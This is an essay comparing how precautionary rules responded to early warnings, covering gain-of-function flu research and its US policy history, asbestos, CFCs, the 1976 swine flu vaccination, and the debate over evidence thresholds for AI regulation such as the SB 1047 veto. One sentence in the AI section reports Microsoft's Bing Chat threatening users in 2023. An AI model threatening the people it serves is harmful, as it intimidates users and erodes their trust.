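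The first objection is statistical. If nobody has observed an event in n years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n a year. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is 0.15% a year, not much lower than the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Fouchier also noted that a decade of similar flu experiments had produced no infections. But only a few laboratories did such work, so one would expect no infections even at a rate of one per 500 laboratory-years.

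Fouchier had little or no direct data for three of the adjustments, all round numbers: a factor of 10 for the facility and two factors of 100. Together they divide the risk by 100,000. With only his other adjustments, a laboratory would have between a one in 4 million and a one in 400,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Combined with Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, those odds still give an expected loss of about 4 to 3,500 lives a year for each laboratory.

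Fouchier also wrongly multiplied the safeguards as if they would fail independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure, so a single unnoticed mistake defeats both. Even a perfect quarantine reduces the risk a hundredfold only if staff catch 99 of every 100 infections in time. In most recorded laboratory infections, investigators could not identify a direct cause, which suggests that people often fail to notice the mistake.

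Fouchier had a stronger argument about the number of deaths. The 60% fatality rate comes from patients ill enough to be tested, and nobody knew how many mild cases doctors had missed. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there was little evidence of many mild cases but accepted that the question was open. Fouchier was also right that a general accident rate poorly describes an unusually careful laboratory. But he was the inventor on a related patent and received funding for the work, so he was not a neutral judge of how careful his laboratory was. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a stake in the outcome to direct the assessment.

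The argument about ferrets affects the benefits of the research as well as the risks. If only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets would also be dangerous to people, the risk is a quarter as large, but three out of four viruses that health officials find by looking for the same genetic changes in nature will be harmless. Fouchier maintained that scientists can still learn how flu spreads by studying ferrets. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015) later supported the middle position that ferret experiments help to identify worrying strains but use too few animals to classify them reliably.

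Neither side quantified the benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as other flu research or better vaccines. They also noted that nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began. Fouchier replied that flu pandemics arise naturally about every 30 years and that the next one is far likelier to come from nature than from a laboratory. The natural risk is a good reason to study flu, but laboratory risk adds to it, so the experiments would be justified only if they reduced the natural risk by more than the risk they added.

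### What the commissioned assessment could settle

To inform the board's advice, NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific for an independent study, which took eight months and ran to about a thousand pages. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, by the study's leader, Casagrande (2016), presents the results as comparisons between altered and natural viruses, which allowed the study to rank experiments by risk. The study found that many alterations add little or no danger. But a flu strain that spread like a pandemic virus and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would be more dangerous than any known natural strain.

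Gryphon also found that theft deserved as much attention as accidents. If someone stole a virus and secretly infected a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would equal the risk from accidental infections. Fouchier's calculation did not cover theft, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had left it for later study.

But a comparison with natural strains cannot show whether either risk is acceptable, and it could not settle whether a laboratory would start a pandemic once in 1,000 years or once in 33 billion. Casagrande said it was impossible to convert faster spread between ferrets into a rate of spread in human cities. To fill gaps in the published data on laboratory practice, the team interviewed people who did the work. These people knew the most about it but also had an interest in seeing it continue. Outsiders had little time to check the results. Klotz (2015) complained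 in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* of having less than a month to comment, and examined only the chapter on accidents.

The board recommended ending the pause once the government had a system for reviewing the riskiest projects. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted one in December 2017 and lifted the pause, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. Research triggered review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The pathogen had to be "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in people, and someone had to have increased its transmissibility or virulence, so even dangerous natural viruses did not qualify.

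So the government resumed funding without settling how likely an escape was. It had replaced a general halt with case-by-case forecasts that depended on the phrase "reasonably anticipated". In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the framework gave funders no standard for interpreting that phrase. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, had already asked the government to publish its reviews before experiments began, because outsiders could not see how it reached its decisions.

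### Two pandemics with disputed origins

A pandemic confirmed to have begun in a laboratory would be much better evidence than any of these calculations. There are two candidates, and scientists disagree about whether each began in a laboratory.

In 1977, a strain of H1N1 influenza that had disappeared 20 years earlier began spreading in China and the Soviet Union, and then around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Flu viruses normally change quickly as they spread, so most experts think this one had spent the intervening years in a freezer. Some experts, including Lipsitch and Galvani in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), have treated it as a probable laboratory accident. Others suspect a vaccine trial, because researchers at the time were giving people live flu viruses.

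Fouchier argued that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories in 1977 had few of today's safeguards. Both points are fair, and the case is weak evidence of how often a modern laboratory would release a virus. It is better evidence about the second factor in the calculation. If the virus came from a freezer by either route, scientists have already started one worldwide epidemic, which shows that escaped flu can spread. Nobody had enhanced this virus, though, so a rule against gain-of-function research would not have prevented the epidemic.

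The origin of COVID-19 is more bitterly disputed. Those who favour a natural origin point out that many of the earliest known patients had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. Swabs from its stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. The first SARS virus also reached people through the wildlife trade. Sceptics reply that doctors may have found more cases near the market because they looked there, and that nobody has found an infected market animal.

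Those who favour a laboratory origin stress that the pandemic began in Wuhan, where the Institute of Virology collected bat coronaviruses and altered some of them. The bats known to carry the virus's closest relatives live more than 1,000 kilometres away. China has also not released all the records investigators requested. The main objection is that nobody has shown that the institute had this virus, or one close enough to have produced it. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but said it could not rule out a laboratory one.

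A decision-maker can take a possible laboratory origin of COVID-19 into account without settling the question. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so somebody who puts the chance of a laboratory origin at 10% should attribute an expected 1.5 million deaths to laboratory work. However, people who agree on the death toll can still draw opposite conclusions about gain-of-function research. A laboratory origin could mean that a worker caught an unaltered virus from a sample, which would be a reason for safer laboratories and fieldwork but not for a ban on enhancing viruses. If the virus came from animals, the pandemic strengthens the case for studying which animal viruses threaten people, and some of that research involves altering them.

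### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that covered a longer list of dangerous agents and any work reasonably anticipated to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

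Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, describes the order as a response to a decades-old fear of laboratory escapes that the pandemic had intensified, while people still disagreed about where COVID-19 came from. No new finding had settled that question. The 2014 pause had likewise followed accidents in unrelated work. In both cases, the government changed policy because it suspected a danger, although nobody had shown that gain-of-function research had harmed anyone. Acting on suspicion can be reasonable, but a government that doesn't know which activity, if any, was to blame can easily restrict the wrong one.

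The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy (United States Government, 2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which scientists had asked their colleagues not to create. A new independent body must review work that might lead to one of the outcomes. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

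| Date | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | H5N1 work that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals | Voluntary halt |
| October 2014 | Work reasonably anticipated to enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | No new federal funding |
| December 2017 | Work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Review before funding |
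| May 2025 | Work that may count as dangerous gain-of-function research | Suspension |
| July 2026 | Substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, in any biological agent | Ban, with review of borderline work |

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities and other institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the independent review body are in place. The ban still does not cover private research without federal money, though a government working group is to consider further rules. NIH is also replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines it first issued in 1976. Its draft, published in August as a *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biological hazards but reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

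### Lists of agents or expected properties

A 2012 US policy already required reviews of experiments with almost the same seven outcomes, but only for 15 listed agents and toxins. A list is easy to apply because a researcher can check it in a minute and an inspector will get the same answer. But it covers only the dangers that people foresaw when they wrote it, and the 2012 list included no coronaviruses.

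A trigger based on expected properties can cover viruses that nobody has named yet, but it requires someone to predict an experiment's result in advance. The 2026 policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in nearly the same words. Neither policy gives a numerical threshold. Fouchier and his critics disagreed about whether an existing virus would spread between people, so experts will presumably also disagree about viruses that have yet to be created.

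The likelihood in this test also covers only the chance that the agent acquires a dangerous property, not the chance that it escapes, which was the main subject of the dispute in 2014 and 2015. An experiment can therefore meet the definition even in the safest laboratory in the world. This avoids an argument that nobody could settle, but it gives laboratories less credit for better containment.

Under the policy's second trigger, a scientist whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognize and report such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

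*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the US health department's preparedness office, ASPR, calls the result "a single, clear standard", but many scientists find it unclear. Huxiu reports that Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University expects the policy to discourage all research on infectious diseases, including work it does not ban.

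## Which warning signs came before harm

Ozone loss is the only one of the four feared harms that scientists have confirmed. The fears about recombinant DNA were largely wrong. Nobody yet knows whether carbon nanotubes cause cancer in people, or whether gain-of-function research has ever started an epidemic.

| Case | First theoretical warning | First measured sign | First restriction | First confirmed harm | Was the fear right? |
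|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | 1973: laboratory staff have antibodies to the tumour virus they handle | 1974: scientists' voluntary halt | None | No, for ordinary gene cloning |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1975: balloons find CFCs in the stratosphere | 1978: US ban on most spray cans | 1985: ozone loss over Antarctica | Yes, and the loss was worse than forecast |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1998 | 2008: nanotubes cause cancer in mice | 2013: recommended US limit for workplace air | None in people | Undecided |
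| Gain-of-function research | 2011 | 2014: accidents with other pathogens in US government laboratories | 2012: scientists' voluntary halt | None; two pandemics have disputed origins | Undecided |

The two voluntary halts came within three years of the first warning, before anyone had tested the danger. Governments took four years to ban CFC sprays and 15 to recommend a limit for nanotubes. The scientists who acted quickly did not have better evidence, but stopping was easy for them because their halts were short and they controlled the work themselves.

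Only the CFC case has a measurable lead time. The report of Antarctic ozone loss came eleven years after the theory, but ozone over Halley had been falling since the late 1970s, so the harm began within about five years of the warning.

### What each kind of sign was good for

The earliest warnings came from theory. They were right about CFCs and mostly wrong about recombinant DNA, although competent scientists raised the alarm in both cases. One difference is that by 1974 chemists had measured several of the steps by which CFCs from spray cans could destroy ozone, while biologists had hardly any data on the steps by which laboratory work could cause an epidemic. A theory probably deserves more weight when scientists have measured more of its steps, though two cases aren't enough to establish a rule.

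Toxicologists used resemblance to a known hazard to decide which nanotubes to test first. But resemblance can also mislead. In 1976, a new flu virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, but the new virus did not spread.

Experiments did the most to separate real dangers from imaginary ones. The polyoma tests made recombinant DNA look safer, and the mouse tests made long nanotubes look more dangerous. But both sets of results came years after the warnings that prompted them. Animal tests can also be a poor guide to human risk. The artificial sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the United States required a warning label on products containing it. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that causes cancer in rats appears irrelevant to humans.

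Routine monitoring is a good way to find problems nobody expected, but it tends to find them late. It detected the Antarctic ozone hole, which no theory had predicted, only after the loss had been growing for years.

Governments responded quickly to near misses, but sometimes acted against the wrong activity. In 2014, for example, accidents with other pathogens led to the pause on gain-of-function funding. People can also credit near misses with changes that were already happening. Some critics of precaution blame the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for ending the construction of new American reactors. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, point out that by late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecasters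 had expected.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

The two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013, contain 34 case studies. The European Environment Agency counts only five of them as examples of precaution, including the EU's ban on antibiotics in animal feed, which it calls belated.

Asbestos had one of the longest delays between warning and action. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg start with an 1898 report by Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, that the dust had injured workers' lungs. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the story. Murray added that factories were now trying to control the dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in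 the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

The first warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain made no rules on asbestos dust until 1931, after a government study of 363 workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. The authorities had brought only two prosecutions under the rules by 1968 and did not update them until 1969. In 1998, a century after the first warning, the government decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in use. By then, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

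The first reports of injuries from radiation came even earlier, in 1896. In the 1950s, shoe shops were still using X-rays on children's feet.

Deane and the first reports on radiation described people who were already ill. These delays therefore show how slowly institutions responded to victims they could have examined, but provide little evidence about how they treat dangers that are still speculative. One reason for the slow response was that, in virtually all of the agency's cases, companies expected to profit from continuing because other people would bear most of the cost of the damage.

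In three cases, regulators acted soon after diagnosis, when only four to seven people had become ill. The substances were DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women; vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic; and the pesticide DBCP. DES and vinyl chloride caused very rare cancers, which observant doctors noticed, and DBCP reduced men's sperm counts, which the victims noticed themselves. DES harms people before birth, but the damage may not appear until they are adults, so the evidence came much too late for those already exposed.

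### The search for false alarms

The agency's first volume included no case studies of false alarms. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples, but none of the suggestions held up. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched for false alarms systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and Hansen and Tickner updated that work for the 2013 volume.

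They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called excessive regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. For this evidence, they relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, on national reviews if not, and on journal articles if there were neither.

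| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 32 | 36% |
| Real risk | 28 | 32% |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | 13% |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | 8% |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | 7% |
| False alarm | 4 | 5% |

The real risks include ozone depletion, which a 1994 book had dismissed.

Two of the four false alarms were saccharin and food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. In 1968 US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, among other problems. They approved few further uses until the 1980s, by which time international reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million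 a year.

The other two were not restrictions on a technology. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided the country should plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to ruin much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did much less damage. The fourth was a mass vaccination against swine flu, the only case in which the researchers found that the precaution itself had killed people.

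### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one from 1918 and had appeared late in the flu season, as new strains often did before returning in force the next year. Experts believed that every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. In March, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

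The decision was reasonable on these figures. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the cost-loss rule would justify spending $135 million when the probability of a similar pandemic was above about 7%, ignoring side effects.

One government adviser suggested an alternative, which was to make the vaccine but store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) and a few colleagues dismissed the idea during a coffee break because people might die while the vaccine was being distributed. Their worry was reasonable, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the massive outbreaks began. But the advisory committee never properly discussed the option, and many of the experts who met with the president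 thought the meeting was a formality.

Officials also had evidence that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys also suggested that it was mild. These studies were small, but they tested the virus itself, whereas the case for a pandemic relied on patterns in earlier epidemics.

The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the CDC suspended the programme over Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, though this was an interim count and some would have happened without the vaccine. The disease affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At that rate, 40 million vaccinations would mean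 200 to 400 cases. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

### Why four is probably too low

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their count doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the result depends heavily on how they treated the 32 undecided cases. If regulators acted in all 32, they regulated 64 risks classed as real, false or undecided. False alarms make up 6% of those 64 if every undecided risk is real, but 56% if every one is imaginary.

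The definition also makes it hard for a case to qualify as a false alarm. Regulation of something that is 60% likely to be harmless counts as undecided. Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the standard for calling a risk real was looser, because the researchers treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might classify some cases differently but stand by the overall result.

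Defining false alarms by government measures alone leaves out other harm from unfounded fears. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Because no government restricted the vaccine, this case is not a false alarm under that definition.

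Recombinant DNA is not among the 88 cases. The closest entry, genetically modified organisms, mainly concerns crops and food, and Hansen and Tickner call it undecided. The 1974 moratorium would fail their first condition because scientists imposed it on themselves. The 1976 NIH guidelines are a better candidate because a government agency made them a condition of funding. By 1983, after millions of clones and no demonstrated hazard, most biologists would surely have been more than 67% confident that ordinary gene cloning in weakened bacteria did not pose the suspected risk. For that work, the guidelines meet both conditions, so Hansen and Tickner missed at least one false alarm. The experiments that the guidelines banned remain undecided.

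A different list of warnings has a much higher error rate. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who reviewed 31 public warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. With a generation of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of them valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. He counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them, so the 42% and the other study's 5% measure different things.

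None of these percentages measures how often fears about speculative risks come true. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards, nearly all of which had done harm. Hansen and colleagues started from accusations of excessive regulation, which leaves out any sensible rule that nobody complained about. Mazur started from public controversies, which leaves out warnings that never reached the newspapers. In many of the cases, people had already been exposed or injured, so the risk was no longer speculative. The four debates compared here are no better as a sample, since people remember them for their importance.

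Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, write that choosing cases for their prominence is "an invitation to bias and error". They listed 2,878 risks from published sources and drew 100 at random. Estimating how often fears about a risk prove right would require a sample like this, but they used theirs to compare how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each risk and did not judge which fears had been right.

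### Signs that could not have come in time

Some harms happen without any near misses first, so a clean safety record is weak evidence of safety. If a laboratory worker catches a virus and infects nobody else, that near miss can lead to better precautions. Asbestos gives no such warning, because nothing visible happens between breathing it in and developing the disease. There may also be no near miss with an organism that spreads the first time it escapes.

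Harms that appear long after exposure are even harder to detect in time. Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes asbestos. British deaths from it were expected to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did, so most of the people who would die had already breathed the dust by the time the death toll became alarming.

A long delay also makes studies out of date. Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the expected rate among long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale, in northern England. But few of them had worked 20 years under the dust controls that followed the 1931 rules, so nobody could tell how dangerous the improved factory was. By the time anyone could, conditions would have changed again. This problem, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna", lets a company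 say truthfully that all the known victims worked under the old conditions.

In other cases, researchers missed existing signs because they were looking elsewhere. They mostly studied asbestos factories, although people who installed the material often breathed more dust. When Irving Selikoff examined American insulation workers in the 1960s, 339 of the 392 with at least 20 years' exposure had asbestosis. He had found the workers through their trade union because the company refused to release its records. Research budgets can create similar gaps. Over about two decades, the EU spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3% of that funding went to looking for hazards.

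People can't watch for a harm they haven't imagined. The agency dates the discovery of the link between asbestos and mesothelioma to about 1959. Before then, nobody could have chosen the right thing to measure, except by luck.

### Features of useful signs

A warning sign is easier to interpret if it rarely appears without the danger. Asbestos causes both lung cancer and mesothelioma, but lung cancer has other causes, especially smoking. Doctors began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, but the British government did not accept it as grounds for compensation until the 1980s. Mesothelioma is very rare. In 1960, researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases, all but two in people who had been exposed to asbestos, and most experts accepted the link within four years. Guillain-Barré syndrome is also rare, which is why about a hundred reports were enough to halt a vaccination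 programme that had reached 40 million people.

Mazur found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than when they came from government officials or campaigners. They were also more often right when they did not follow a series of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. These are only tendencies in 31 cases, and there were important exceptions. Rachel Carson, for example, was not working as a research scientist when she warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*.

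Measuring the people with the most exposure also helps, since they are likely to show harm first. Studies of only current employees can miss this harm because the sickest workers have left. The 1930 study behind Britain's asbestos rules had this flaw, so its figure of a quarter was probably too low.

When harm takes a long time to appear, the most useful warning signs are properties of the material itself or early steps towards the harm. The agency's list of features that may justify precaution includes how long a substance persists, whether it builds up in living things and how far it spreads. Scientists can often measure these before anyone falls ill. Persistence is a reason to act on weaker evidence, as with CFCs, although it doesn't show that a substance is dangerous. Scientists can then check whether the feared process has begun by measuring an early step, such as chlorine monoxide in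 the stratosphere or nanotubes reaching the lining of an animal's chest.

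## The dispute over how much evidence AI rules need

Almost everyone who argues about AI rules says they should rest on evidence. In 2021 the Biden administration issued a memorandum telling US agencies to follow the best available science. Four years later the Trump administration withdrew it and issued an order titled "Restoring Gold Standard Science", as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues recount in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). The two administrations had sharply different views on regulation, so agreeing to use evidence doesn't settle how much of it a government needs before restricting AI, or whether a government may make companies produce evidence that doesn't exist yet.

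### The case for a high threshold

In September 2024, seventeen researchers, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks. Their reason was that a major law passed without understanding those risks may do more harm than good. They didn't say which policies count as highly committal. If the phrase means expensive or hard to reverse, their demand fits the cost-loss rule and the economics of waiting.

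Some participants in the dispute wanted evidence of *marginal risk*, which is the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. If one in 1,000 amateurs who try to make a poison succeeds with a search engine, and three in 1,000 succeed with a chatbot, the marginal risk is two in 1,000. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, takes the stricter position that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks. Any estimate of marginal risk is partly speculative for models that nobody has built yet, so Casado's condition could postpone new rules indefinitely.

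The result also depends on the baseline. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second, equally careless laboratory wouldn't excuse the first. Similarly, if several companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little. This argument is a good objection to using competitors' models as the baseline, but not to using search engines as one.

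Arvind Narayanan, who also signed the September 2024 paper, and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, object to the probabilities themselves. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways. Insurers use records of similar events, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical theory and thousands of observed small impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a months-long tournament in 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting other events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

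| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median estimate would justify a restriction with the 1.25% threshold from the earlier example, but the superforecasters' median would not. Both would justify a much cheaper measure with a threshold of 0.1%.

Track records can't show which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows the probabilities but never gives a figure below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

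They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify halting AI development, so they want anyone who proposes such restrictions to justify their risk estimate.

This is a strong argument against relying on any particular figure, but a weaker one against acting, because evidence of danger doesn't have to be a probability. The forecasts of ozone loss kept changing, but the mechanism behind them was sound. A reader of the essay also pointed out that the uncertainty applies to arguments against restrictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk.

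### The veto of SB 1047

Five days after Bommasani and colleagues published their paper, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. According to the commentary *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the bill would mainly have required a company spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols. Companies would also have needed the ability to turn off models they directly controlled, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

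In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that any California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not asking for proof of harm.

His most specific objection was to the bill's trigger, which was based on a model's cost and the computing power used to train it. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that a large one might do only basic tasks. This objection is about which models a law should cover, so better evidence about catastrophes would not answer it. The point about small models, if anything, supports a broader law.

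Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had argued more directly from the evidence, writing to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. That was true, but a law meant to prevent the first such disaster can't rely on records of earlier ones. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

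Newsom also asked Li and two other experts to help California develop an approach to governing AI. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June.

### Why the existing evidence may be skewed

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a policymaker who looks only at existing evidence will overlook some dangers. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies may also avoid writing dangers down. The paper quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could be used against the company in court.

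Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily detect openly bigoted statements and train a model not to make them, but subtler biases in how the model describes different groups remain. Many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflect its general ability. A clean record may also be weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, in 1986.

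Casper and colleagues think these problems make AI look safer than it is, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the selection of forecasters makes it look more dangerous. Both criticisms could be right, since one concerns measurements and the other concerns predictions, but neither shows how large the bias is.

### Rules that restrict and rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and *process* rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason not to postpone a process rule, because process rules are meant to fix that lack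 of understanding.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 goals for rules that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Developers might have to register their most advanced models with a government, report their own risk assessments, allow outsiders to assess risks too, and report serious incidents. The list also includes protection for employees who report violations. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals and the United States one.

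The distinction partly answers Newsom's objection to the trigger. If a law uses cost or computing power to decide who must register, wrongly including a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork. If it uses the same trigger to keep models off the market, that mistake could be very expensive. But neither law would cover a dangerous small model.

In practice the two kinds of rule overlap. One of the 15 goals is to make developers document whether they have procedures for shutting down a model. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut it down, which could have meant changing the system. Most of the bill was about writing and publishing protocols, but the duty to follow them could have constrained a company a great deal, depending on what it had promised in them.

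Process rules also burden companies. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome steps on the list, but that does little to help smaller companies. Another worry is that disclosure will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

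### The tobacco comparison

Companies have stressed uncertainty in public about risks their own research had identified. By the 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one from 1954 found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The California report quotes a tobacco executive who wrote, "Doubt is our product". The first US regulation, a one-line warning on cigarette packs, came in 1966. Similarly, oil companies' scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately from the 1960s to the 1980s, while the companies publicly called such forecasts uncertain.

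Casper and colleagues see the same tactic in the debate over AI. They quote a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a critic of climate policy in 1990 and the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and ask readers to guess who said what. The statements do sound alike, but an honest scientist who thought the evidence was weak would also sound like this.

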